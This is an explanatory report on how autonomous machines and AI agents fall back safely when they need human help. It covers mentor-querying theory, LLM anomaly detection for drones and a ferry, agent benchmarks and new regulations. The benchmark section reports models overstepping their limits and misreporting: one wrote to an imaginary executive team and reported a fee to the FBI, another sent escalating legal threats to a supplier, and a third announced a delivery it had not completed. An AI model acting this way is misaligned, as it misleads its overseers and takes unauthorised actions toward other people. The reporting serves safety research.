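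That product falls quickly. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. To have a 99% chance of getting through them all, it needs about a 99.999% chance at each step.

Plaut and colleagues define the agent's regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own. If the mentor has a 99% chance and the agent 90%, the regret is 0.09. Most research on this kind of learning only requires the average regret per step to approach zero, so an algorithm that chooses advertisements can make 1,000 mistakes in a million steps and still count as a success. When one mistake can be final, the total regret has to approach zero.

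The first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls towards zero, its regret in the worst case approaches 1 as the run gets longer. In that case, the agent almost surely causes a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided with certainty.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and chooses the right action in each independently, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and there it can only guess. If it guesses wrong half the time, it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Even if each mistake carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 80,000.

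### When a few questions are enough

The negative result depends on a mentor whose behaviour has no pattern. A real engineer might stop a pump whenever its bearing gets hotter than some temperature, and an agent that works out that temperature can do the same in every case. Plaut and colleagues show that both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help can approach zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class. In this technical sense, a learnable class must not be flexible enough to fit every possible pattern of answers. For some classes, the theorem also requires that situations are not concentrated too heavily in a few places.

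The agent also needs a way to use old answers in new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means an action the mentor took in one situation is almost as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one, with a possible loss that grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations.

Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help at random steps and uses the answers to update the weights. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is now considering. The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the risk of each mistake. The total risk is at most the number of mistakes multiplied by the risk of each.

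As a rough example, suppose a run lasts a million steps and one number, such as a temperature, describes the situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds allow about 100 mistakes, each with an added risk of 1 in 10,000, or about 1% in total. The agent asks for help about 100,000 times at random and about 10,000 times because the situation is unfamiliar. Over a billion steps, the total risk falls to about 0.1% and the agent asks on about 3% of steps.

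A longer run has a lower total risk because the algorithm uses a stricter definition of "familiar" for it. The designer chooses the length in advance, and running for longer doesn't in itself make the agent safer.

### Choices that nobody can reverse

The 2024 theorem compares the agent and the mentor in the same sequence of situations. But actions can change which situations come next, and some changes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without help. If it chooses wrongly, every later action is equally bad, so evaluating only its later choices would reveal no errors in them.

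The 2025 paper compares the total rewards that the mentor and the agent each earn from the same starting point. Plaut and colleagues prove that, even without restarting, the agent's average loss per step can approach zero while it asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

Their proof splits the lost reward into the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same situation and the loss from ending up in worse situations. The first is small because the agent rarely departs from the mentor in a way that matters. For the second, suppose the earlier result limits the total chance of a harmful departure to *R*. A departure can lose at most the reward of all *T* steps, so the expected loss is at most about *T* × *R*. If *R* approaches zero, so does the average loss per step.

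The guarantee weakens quickly as more numbers are needed to describe the situation. With ten numbers, the agent may have to ask on roughly half the steps in a million-step run, again leaving out constants. The bound would not fall to 10% of steps until the run reached about 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is slight in high dimensions and suggest giving the agent some recorded data to start from. A machine with dozens of sensors would need such data or a much simpler description of its situation.

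The agent also has to measure similarity correctly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as alike. The Cruise car made a comparable error when it classified its impact as a side collision although a woman was under the car. An agent that classified the situation as familiar would not have asked for help.

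*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses pessimism instead of a measure of distance. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that an enormous loss, −*L*, is possible. After a long series of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and believes it could lose a great deal. Whenever the value it predicts falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor.

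They prove that, if *L* is large enough, the agent's own policy will never trigger an event that a short computer program can recognise unless a mentor has triggered it first. The expected number of these safety handovers stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs. But the limit grows with *L*, and the required *L* doubles with every extra bit in the program. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an *L* of around 10³⁰ or more, so the limit is of little use for predicting how often a real system would ask for help. It is also impossible for a computer to run the agent exactly as defined.

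### When the mentor is late, busy or absent

All of these theorems assume that a mentor responds within the same time step, before the agent has to act. That assumption did not hold for the robotaxis in San Francisco, which waited in a queue, or for NEAR, which was out of contact for 27 hours.

A small share of unanswered questions is enough to undo the guarantee. In the million-step example, the agent asks about 10,000 times because a situation is unfamiliar. Suppose that 1% of those questions get no answer and that each unanswered one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe. The total risk from those 100 unanswered questions is about 10%, compared with 1% in the theorem. In the billion-step run, the agent asks about a million of these questions, 10,000 go unanswered, and catastrophe is almost certain. The number of questions keeps growing even though the share of steps with a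 question falls. Unanswered random questions matter much less, because the agent can carry on and learn from the next one.

A mentor's time also costs money. The 2025 paper bounds the mistakes of an agent that can ask only a fixed number of random questions. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to that number, so halving the questions about doubles the possible mistakes. That may be acceptable if each mistake does little harm, but the designer has to decide this before knowing how hard the mentor's policy is to learn.

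A machine that learns from an expert who takes over when something goes wrong can learn the wrong lesson if the expert steps in late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) study this problem in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. If a robot drifts off its path and the expert steps in just before it hits a tree, the robot learns how to avoid the tree but may not learn to stay on the path. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, they trained the same method on equal amounts of data with different delays. With long delays, the humanoid received about 20% less reward than with short ones, and its runs ended in failure about three times as often. The expert was a program, because people found the humanoid too hard to control.

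They then developed a method that takes the delay into account. After each takeover, the expert rates how late it came, from 1 for a minor slip to 4 for a crash that has already happened or is unavoidable. The method uses these ratings to estimate which earlier actions led to the takeover, and trains the machine to avoid them. In a simulated highway task with human experts, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for a standard method that ignored the timing. With only rough ratings, the new method's failure rate was 58%. The improvement is large, but the car still fails too often to drive unsupervised.

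Zhu and colleagues also point out that experts may respond more slowly as a machine improves, because they trust it to correct small errors. This is a difficulty for any system designed to ask for help less and less often. The theorems assume that the mentor does not change, but a person who gets one request a month may have forgotten how the plant works.

Some of this work tries to do without a mentor. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes an agent that learns to avoid fatal states it has never experienced, using a form of memory inspired by the way people learn fear from others. Plaut and colleagues suggest learning from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as someone might become more careful with food after serious food poisoning, but their current model does not include this. Ebtekar and Cohen allow a trusted AI policy to serve as the mentor.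 A policy that runs on the machine itself can't be out of contact, but someone has to establish that it is safe in the unfamiliar situations where it will take over.

A backup controller can make waiting for a human safer if the machine asks while it is well inside the recoverable region. Suppose the car from the braking example detects an obstacle it can't identify and allows ten seconds for a human to answer. If it keeps driving at 20 metres per second while it waits, it has to ask at least 240 metres away, because it travels 200 metres during the wait and needs 40 to stop. If it instead brakes to 5 metres per second as soon as it asks, 75 metres is enough. If no answer comes in that time, the backup stops the car just short of the obstacle, provided the road behind is clear enough for it to stop there.

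## Language and vision models that choose what to do until a human arrives

A monitor that checks only speed and distance would let a delivery drone land on a burning pad. Language models may recognise such dangers because they have learned about fires, divers and fallen cargo from far more text and pictures than any robot's own records contain. But they take seconds to answer, and the machine has to do something in the meantime.

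### A quick alarm and a slower judgement

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) split the work between two models in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. The faster model turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for scenes with similar meanings. A detector compares this embedding with stored ones from ordinary operation and raises an alarm if none is similar enough. This takes about a twentieth of a second on a computer small enough for a drone.

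The researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of the ordinary scenes pass when the detector compares each with the rest. About one ordinary scene in 20 therefore sets off a false alarm. This is tolerable only because the alarm starts a larger language model rather than triggering a fallback directly. The larger model receives the description and a list of possible responses, and either picks one or lets the machine carry on.

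In tests on written descriptions of scenes for a warehouse robot, a self-driving taxi and an air taxi, detectors built on small models spotted anomalies better than GPT-4, provided the stored scenes covered enough of the ordinary objects. Judging whether an anomaly mattered took a larger model. For the air taxi, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time when it reasoned step by step, while the much smaller Llama 2 was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-4 still classed 11% of the dangerous anomalies as harmless.

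The detector also needs an accurate description of the scene. In a driving simulator, the best text-based version averaged 94% accuracy when the researchers corrected the list of objects, but about 70% with the list the vision software produced. That software had been trained on real photographs, so it would probably do better on a road than it did with the simulator's artificial images. Another version, which compared pictures directly, wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary scenes on familiar routes and 57% on new ones.

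### Keeping the escape routes open

While the slow model works, the drone must not fly anywhere that would make the model's answer useless. Suppose it can abandon its delivery by landing in a field or a car park. The planner continually computes one route to the destination and one to each of these recovery areas, making the recovery routes identical for their first few seconds. The length of this shared stretch, *K*, is the longest time the language model should need.

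When the alarm goes off, the drone leaves its normal route and follows the shared stretch, which usually makes it slow down. When the model's answer arrives, every recovery area on the list is still within reach, and the drone flies to the chosen one or resumes its delivery. The recovery areas must be places where the drone can stay, such as the ground.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone always has at least one recovery route, and that it reaches the chosen area within the planning horizon if the answer comes within *K*. They also simulated 500 flights in which the model could take up to 1.5 seconds:

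| Planner | Flights that reached the area the model chose |
| --- | --- |
| Looks for a recovery route only after the answer arrives | 15% |
| Keeps recovery routes open but ignores the model's delay | 23% |
| Keeps recovery routes open for the whole delay | 100% |

A delay of a second and a half made most recoveries fail when the planner did not account for it. The score measures only whether the drone reached the location the model chose, so a poor choice can still count as a success.

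A real drone then had to land on a red box, with a blue box and a hovering zone as alternatives. It landed on the red box when that was clear, went to the blue box when another drone occupied the red one, and hovered when drones occupied both. A keyboard on the floor set off the alarm because it was unfamiliar, but the language model judged it harmless and the drone landed as planned. These demonstrations show that the parts work together at up to one metre per second, but there were far too few to estimate a failure rate.

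### When the model runs out of time

For the real drone, the researchers timed 500 queries to GPT-3.5, which took 3.1 seconds on average. They set *K* to 4.3 seconds, long enough for 95% of the answers. No answers were late in the test flights, but if 5% were late in service, a fleet would have about an even chance of at least one late answer in its first 14 alarms. Late answers would probably come in groups, because an overloaded server would delay many at once.

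A better model can make it harder to respond in time. GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step. A drone flying at one metre per second covers at most 19 metres in that time, but a car travelling at a steady 20 metres per second would cover 380.

Sinha and colleagues leave open whether software could select a fallback automatically when the model runs out of time. Their proof suggests that a ranking fixed in advance could partly solve this. The recovery routes available at the alarm remain available until *K* expires, so the ranking would always give the drone something it could physically do, though it might still be the wrong thing. In the test where both boxes were full, a ranking that put the blue box first would have sent the drone down onto another drone. Hovering would be a better first choice for as long as the battery allowed, because it leaves the other options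 open.

### A small ferry with numbered options

In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) adapt the fast and slow design to boats and specify a fallback for late answers. Their system, Semantic Lookout, is meant to keep a vessel safe from an alert until a remote operator takes over, as a draft international code for autonomous ships would require. They tried it on a five-metre research ferry in a sheltered harbour.

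At the alert, Semantic Lookout takes a single image from the forward camera and works through these steps:

1. It separates water from everything else in the image.
2. It draws straight paths ahead of the boat and discards any that leave the water or pass within 40 pixels of something that isn't water.
3. It keeps up to 15 of the remaining paths, spread across the view, and prints their numbers on the image. Option 0 is to hold station, which means staying in the same place.
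4. A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, returns one number with a few words on what it has recognised and why it matters.
5. The boat follows that path at one knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears.

If the answer is late or malformed, or if no path remains after the second step, the boat holds station and notifies the operator. The operator can use the joystick throughout, with at least half the authority over the thrusters from the first touch and full authority shortly afterwards.

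KnowNo's robot arm could wait motionless for an answer, but the ferry needs power, working thrusters and a reliable position to stay in place. The researchers also assume that the ferry is at rest when the alert comes. A moving vessel would need something like the initial stretch shared by Sinha and colleagues' plans to cover the seconds before the model replies.

Another weakness is that the 40-pixel margin represents many metres beside a distant quay but much less beside a nearby one, where the boat has the least room. Christensen and colleagues suggest adding sensors that measure distance, such as radar.

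### Forty harbour scenes

The researchers tested 21 combinations of model and settings on 40 scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and the people were real, but an image generator had added the fires and signs to photographs taken from the ferry.

The first test measured how well each model described the hazard, its implications and a sensible response. GPT-5 at its highest setting scored 0.87 out of 1 but took 59 seconds per image. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds, so the extra time improved the score only slightly. GPT-5 also graded the answers, which may have favoured OpenAI's models, although it wasn't told which company's model had written each one.

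Nearly every model recognised the fires. The diver's flag was much harder, with a best score of 0.62. Some models misidentified it as an ordinary buoy, and others detected a flag but did not infer that people might be under the water.

Choosing a path was harder for the models than describing the scene. For each image, at least 11 people marked every option they found acceptable and the one they thought best. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them marked it acceptable, and up to three options could count as best. The researchers compared the models' choices with simple rules that ignored what the objects were.

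| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the best choices | Typical time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, low setting | 27 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 16 seconds |
| GPT-5, minimal setting | 24 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 7 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 6 seconds |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 of 40 | 5 of 40 | None |
| Always hold station | 18 of 40 | 15 of 40 | None |
| Always take the path with the most clearance | 12 of 40 | 2 of 40 | None |
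| Always keep the current course | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 | None |

(The models' choices are the majority of three attempts, with a tie counting as holding station.)

GPT-5 on its low setting beat holding station by nine scenes, so it must have found an acceptable path in at least nine of the 22 scenes where staying put was not acceptable. Those 22 scenes are the reason to use a model. But this setting was the best of 21 tested on the same 40 images, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones, and the uncertainty ranges for the two methods overlap. GPT-4.1 and all four settings of the smallest GPT-5 model scored exactly the same as holding station on both measures, and may have chosen option 0 nearly every time. GPT-4.1 could describe the scenes well, so a good description is poor evidence that a model will steer well.

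In the fire scenes, the researchers also simulated how far the boat would get from the flames. After a minute, GPT-5's chosen paths took it 3.5 metres further away on average, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. One scene accounted for 19.5 metres, more than half the total over the ten scenes. The average for the other nine was about 1.7 metres, a small improvement on holding station, which scored zero by definition.

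These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well read a diver's flag better, but they would still be choosing what to do from a single still image.

### How long a human takes to take over

Christensen and colleagues collect some evidence on how long the boat would have to manage by itself. In an experiment with highly automated inland vessels, people needed more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simplified situations. A survey about merchant ships suggested that taking control could take minutes, because someone may have to walk to the controls and then work out what is happening. A third study found that operators did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, and that their performance also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond.

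If a human takes over after 20 seconds, a model that answers in seven leaves 13 seconds for the manoeuvre, in which a boat at one knot moves about seven metres. A model that needs 30 seconds would answer after the human had taken over. If the human needs three minutes, almost any of the models is fast enough, but one decision may not be enough, because a swimmer can drift across the chosen path in that time and Semantic Lookout doesn't choose again. The researchers recommend a model that answers within ten seconds and repeats its assessment, with a slower one as a second opinion when time allows.

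They ran the whole sequence five times on the water, with a diver's flag on a blue buoy. It worked each time, although the model they had picked because it handled diver's flags well took about 30 seconds to answer. In one run, the model chose a path down the middle of the channel, clear of the buoy, and the operator then took over and steered to the dock. All five operators took control safely, including three who had never driven a boat.

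The trial doesn't show how quickly a person could respond to a surprise, because staff brought each operator to the desk only after the boat had begun its manoeuvre. Several operators couldn't tell whether the boat was acting or only suggesting an action, and they found the model's explanation too long to read then. A poor explanation could lengthen the takeover time that the system was supposed to cover.

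The researchers also triggered the alerts by hand. In a separate test, their automatic detector caught all ten images with artificial hazards and wrongly flagged about 4% of 100 ordinary ones. It checks an image every one or two seconds, so a 4% rate would mean 72 to 144 false alerts an hour if the images were independent. Successive images look alike, so the false alerts would cluster into fewer separate events, but there might still be too many for an operator supervising several boats.

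### Agents with no stable state to settle into

Semantic Lookout chooses one of at most 16 options. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run small businesses and robots, gave its models far more freedom. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model runs a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day, finds suppliers on the web, orders by e-mail, sets prices and sends an assistant to fill the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and often covers several simulated months.

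Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average over five runs, and o3-mini with $907. One person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs in which its behavior broke down.

Many of the failures began when the model tried to stock goods before they had arrived. A supplier's e-mail gave an arrival date, and the model sent its assistant to stock the goods that morning, but they were not due until later in the day. The assistant reported an error, which the model could have resolved by checking again that evening or the next day. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead wrote to an imaginary executive team, declared the business closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods came, and sent the supplier increasingly extreme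 legal threats, eventually giving one second's notice.

The $476 that Sonnet still had would have paid the $2 daily fee for 238 days, so harm was months away. But the model had misread the rules and acted as though ten days without sales would end the business, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees.

A full memory doesn't explain the breakdowns. Backlund and Petersson found almost no relation between the day a model's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. Some models kept selling for weeks after their memory filled up, and others stopped long before.

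In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had models control a real wheeled robot with a tray to deliver butter in an office. Each model attempted each of six tasks five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, while people steering the same robot averaged 95%. One task required the robot to stay until the recipient confirmed having taken the butter, and the six models succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts. Grok 4 announced a delivery and left for its charger six seconds later.

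During early development, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was controlling the robot when its battery ran low and its charging dock failed. The model produced pages of text about an existential crisis, including a musical about docking. The researchers could not reproduce this with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

Sonnet's first replies had been sensible. It reported that docking had timed out and recommended that a person check the dock, but the software around it kept sending the same instruction to dock. Vending-Bench likewise prompted any model that stopped acting to continue its mission. The set-up is therefore partly to blame for the odd behaviour that followed, because it gave the model no way to report a problem and then stop.

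### Results from 2026

The models in those two studies are now old. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent models the larger job of running 20 vending machines from one warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It bases customer demand on six months of real sales records. Orders take three days to arrive, goods expire, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan.

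Shi and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. Four of the five earned less than a set of fixed inventory rules. They report that the models tried actions that weren't feasible, managed their stock commitments badly and didn't use what they had learned to improve their policies.

The result can't show how much models have improved since 2025, because the task is different. AutoVend gives the model a daily report that lists the stock still in transit, which removes much of the confusion that derailed the earlier models. Such a report seems a sensible precaution for a real deployment too. If a company's agent starts to behave strangely, the company could hand the machines over to the fixed rules and, judging by these results, might well lose no money.

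### What a fixed menu buys and what it rules out

A menu of options limits the damage from a model's errors. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had been steering the ferry and had answered with a legal threat, the software would have found no valid number in the reply and held station. Engineers can also test each type of option in advance, which they can't do for every e-mail an agent might write or every sequence of movements it might try.

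In Butter-Bench, one model drove its robot toward some stairs to photograph them and warn people about them, but it controlled the robot so poorly that the robot went over the edge. A filter like the ferry's would have discarded that path if it could distinguish stairs from floor.

The ferry's filter checks only that a path stays on the water and can't detect a diver underneath. The keep-course rule was acceptable in just 5 of the 40 scenes, even though it could pick only from paths that had passed the filter. The filter rules out paths that run into the quay, but the model still has to choose one that avoids the diver.

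The menu of 15 paths also rules out some good responses. The ferry can't reverse or turn round, because every path is straight and lies within the camera's forward view. It also can't radio another vessel, which Christensen and colleagues suggest as a future addition. If someone is in the water, raising the alarm might help them more than any of the 15 paths. A longer menu would help only if the model could choose well from it, and choosing already seems to be the weak point, since the model describes scenes better than it picks paths.

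An action that was safe when the model chose it can become unsafe while the machine carries it out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* reports simulations in which a separate layer of software checked each action an AI agent proposed and then monitored the action while it ran. The layer blocked 96% of unauthorised actions before they started. When conditions changed partway through, methods that checked only beforehand detected none of the resulting violations. Continuous monitoring detected 61% of them and cut the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22%. Semantic Lookout relies on a human to monitor its chosen path, and that human may not have arrived yet.

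Open-ended control is easier to justify when mistakes do little harm and the owner can undo them. A vending agent with 16 fixed options could hardly have found its own suppliers or negotiated prices, and Sonnet's best runs earned far more than the human did. The designer can allow that freedom in normal operation and withdraw it after an anomaly. When a delivery seems to be missing, the agent could be limited to selling what is already in the machine, checking the stock each morning and sending the owner one message. The robot with the broken dock could likewise be limited to parking out of the way after the second failed attempt, reporting the fault, switching off whatever it doesn't need and trying the dock again once an hour.

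## What the rules require when contact is lost

Companies have largely chosen their machines' fallbacks themselves, but regulators are starting to prescribe parts of that choice. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has adopted a safety code for autonomous ships. China has issued its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, and California has rewritten its rules for autonomous vehicles. The EU's Machinery Regulation has new provisions on mobile machines, such as warehouse and field robots, that work without an operator's constant attention. For plants and infrastructure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. (Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment.)

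The most important questions for an unattended machine are whether it must detect situations it cannot handle, what state it must then enter, whether it may depend on a remote human, how long it must operate without human help, and who may restart it.

### Which rules are binding

| Instrument | Applies to | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMO's code for autonomous ships | Cargo ships | No. In effect since 1 July 2026, with a mandatory version planned for 2032 |
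| China's standard GB 44721-2026 | Passenger and goods vehicles with level 3 or 4 automation, except automated parking | Yes, from 1 July 2027 |
| California's autonomous vehicle regulations | Vehicles in testing and in commercial service | Yes. Approved on 28 April 2026, with some parts phased in |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Autonomous mobile machinery, among much else | Yes, from January 2027 |
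| CISA's guidance with allied agencies | Operators of industrial plants and infrastructure | No |

Of the five, only California's rules were both binding and in force at the start of December 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) explains that member states will first try out the voluntary code. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032.

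China moved faster. The industry ministry opened the approval draft for comment on 17 June 2026 and closed it a week later, Xinhua, the state news agency, reported. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), the authorities issued the final standard on 30 July. Companies may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory national standard. (That guide is a detailed list of Chinese rules whose author compiled it with several language models and warns that it is not authoritative.)

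### Detecting the limits

The IMO code has the most detailed scheme for deciding when normal operation should end. The adopted text, in an annex to the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), gives each automated function an "operational design domain", the conditions in which it works safely, such as a maximum wind speed. Each function should be able to detect whether it is inside its domain. The ship has a wider "operational envelope".

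When a function leaves its domain, the ship enters a degraded state but may carry on while it remains inside its envelope. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that the designers defined in advance. If that isn't enough, it follows contingency plans. For example, a ship that loses one of its two radars might continue in clear weather but switch to its fallback state in fog.

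This scheme can detect only the limits that designers thought to measure, and only if the measurements are right. At Taum Sauk, the loose sensors showed an acceptable water level, so the scheme would have placed the controller well inside its domain. The code partly addresses this by calling for a risk assessment that covers events affecting several systems at once, and for independent layers of protection in proportion to the risk.

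China's standard specifies what must trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre, according to Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线* (2026), an interview with Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard. A level 3 car must also check that its driver is fit to take over. It must monitor whether the driver is seated and belted, and assess alertness by at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, in cycles of no more than 30 seconds.

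That directly measures whether a human is available. A level 4 car waiting for a remote assistant needs the same information, but would have to infer it from queue length and connection quality. The IMO code comes closer to a direct measurement by calling for alerts when the remote operations centre itself has a power, software or communication failure.

### Which states are acceptable

Sun told Xinhua that a level 3 car's minimal risk manoeuvre should aim to stop it at the roadside, out of the way of traffic. A level 4 car should aim to reach a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic, which he called a higher requirement. Both are stricter than SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition, which a car can meet by stopping in its lane. Sun was describing the aim of the manoeuvre, so the standard presumably still lets a car with failed sensors stop where it is.

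The standard also requires an automated car to drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive human. A human driver whose phone loses signal on a ring road keeps driving, so it would be hard to argue that a robotaxi that stops abruptly there meets this requirement.

California sets a lower minimum. Section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code, on which the regulations are based, requires that a vehicle be able to come to a complete stop if its technology fails and the operator does not take control. It does not rule out stopping in a traffic lane. The newer rules focus more on dealing with the stopped car. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a company's plan for emergency crews must explain how to remove the vehicle from the road. The company must also give crews access to the manual override.

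The IMO code lets designers choose the fallback state, but it must avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea, and must not itself create an "intolerable risk." Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback available at any time. This flexibility makes sense at sea, because a ship can anchor only in shallow enough water, can drift only where it has room, and needs power to hold its position. But it also means that the quality of the fallback depends on the designers and the national authority that approves the ship.

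The code is also meant to prevent some unnecessary fallbacks. A fire confined to one compartment should not cause a fallback if that compartment has no direct link to the ship's control. If the compartment has such a link, the ship must either remain under control or enter its fallback state.

The CISA guidance recommends failsafes that let an AI system fail without disrupting critical operations. It also warns against using large language models to make safety decisions in industrial plants. Letting a language model choose from a fixed menu like the research ferry's would still go against that advice, because the model would be making the safety decision.

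### Depending on a remote human

The rules come closest to agreement on lost contact. The IMO code, the EU regulation and the Chinese draft of June 2026 all allow a machine to have remote help, but none allows the machine to be dangerous when the link is lost.

According to 凤凰网科技, the Chinese draft says that when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the automated driving system must carry out a reasonable control strategy with its onboard systems and may not leave the problem to remote staff. TechNode reports that the final text is public and covers remote assistance. The official summaries that Xinhua carried in August do not mention the clause, so its final wording may differ.

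As reported, the clause covers more than a lost connection. It would apply to the Wuhan stoppage if the cars did lose their link. It might also apply to the San Francisco blackout, when the link worked but answers came late, if a delay of several minutes counts as a failure of remote assistance. A company could meet the condition on lost connections with a car that pulls over when the signal drops. To meet the condition on remote assistance, it would also need a time limit on every request for help from the car.

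Earlier industry guidance took a similar approach. The *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case*, by the industry consortium AVSC (2023), describes a car that brings itself to a minimal risk condition when a situation exceeds its abilities. Remote assistance can complement that ability.

Chinese cities also regulate the number of remote staff. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that Shanghai's measures of October 2026 require one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, or one per three vehicles with approval. Jiangmen also requires at least one for every three. Waymo had about 43 vehicles per agent. The jobs differ, since a safety officer supervises particular vehicles, but a ratio of one to three would have prevented a queue like San Francisco's. It would not help a car that has lost its connection. Chongqing's new law provides for a safety officer to take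 over a vehicle through a cloud platform, which would not work if the cloud failed.

Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that California's final rule requires a dedicated permit for remote drivers but not for remote assistants, although the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had proposed one for both. Remote assistants need an ordinary driving licence. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) records that the department changed its definitions of the two roles to match SAE's after companies objected to the draft.

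California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a 30-second deadline for answering emergency crews but no deadline for answering the cars. Better-qualified assistants should give fewer wrong answers, but their qualifications don't make the answers arrive sooner.

Under the IMO code for ships, the connection should keep its full capacity after any single failure. If performance drops, the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary. Neither a failure of the remote operations centre nor its later recovery should put the ship at risk. It is sensible to cover recovery because the centre may come back with outdated information about every ship it controls.

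The code also gives good advice on queues. One situation should produce no more than one alert where practicable. An abnormal condition affecting several ships should count as an alarm, and a station overseeing several ships should be able to transfer some to another station. Waymo's blackout flag and request alert serve much the same purpose.

### How long a machine must cope alone

None of these instruments is known to specify how many hours a fallback state must last. The IMO code, which has the strongest wording, says that if a security incident cuts communication, the ship should be able to maintain its fallback state until secure communication and control return, however long that takes. BHP's train, which had a one-hour timer, would not have met this requirement.

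An open-ended duty is hard to check, though. A ship that holds its position with five days of fuel meets the duty only if repairs are finished before the fuel runs out, and nobody can know that in advance. The designers of the BWRX-300 reactor avoided this problem by stating a fixed period of 72 hours, which a regulator can compare with the battery capacity and the water supply. The authority that approves a ship could ask for a similar figure, along with the state the ship enters when the time runs out.

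Shanghai's measures limit part of the wait by requiring a company to send staff within 15 minutes if its driverless test or demonstration vehicle becomes immobilised. This is a reasonable rule for one breakdown, but it would be harder to meet if many cars stopped at once. Suppose 100 cars stop and the company has 20 crews, each of which needs 20 minutes to reach and clear a car. The company could send crews to only 20 cars within the deadline, and the last car would be cleared after 100 minutes. To comply, it would need either five times as many crews or cars that can clear the road by themselves.

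California's two-minute deadline for emergency zones applies to the company's instruction to its fleet, not to the cars' departure. A car that has lost its connection won't receive the instruction. The department changed its definition to match the state's statute after companies complained that the draft went further than the law.

### Who may restart the machine

The EU regulation allows a person to supervise an autonomous machine remotely, but the supervisor may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position. These actions must be possible only while the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or by camera, and its protective devices work. However, the regulation's general rules let a machine in automatic mode restart without anyone's intervention if this creates no hazard.

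Whether a manufacturer can use that exception makes a large practical difference. Suppose a warehouse has 50 robots, and each one loses its connection and stops twice in an eight-hour shift. If a supervisor needs three minutes to check the area before each restart, the checks take five hours of the shift. The company would then have a strong incentive to shorten or skip them. Automatic restarts would save that time, but the manufacturer would have to show that nobody could have stepped in front of a stopped robot unnoticed.

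Designers of an autonomous ship must define in advance how it enters and leaves its fallback state, and must be able to test both. The IMO code does not require a person to approve every recovery, but after a security breach the ship should resume contact with the affected centre only once someone has confirmed that the centre is secure.

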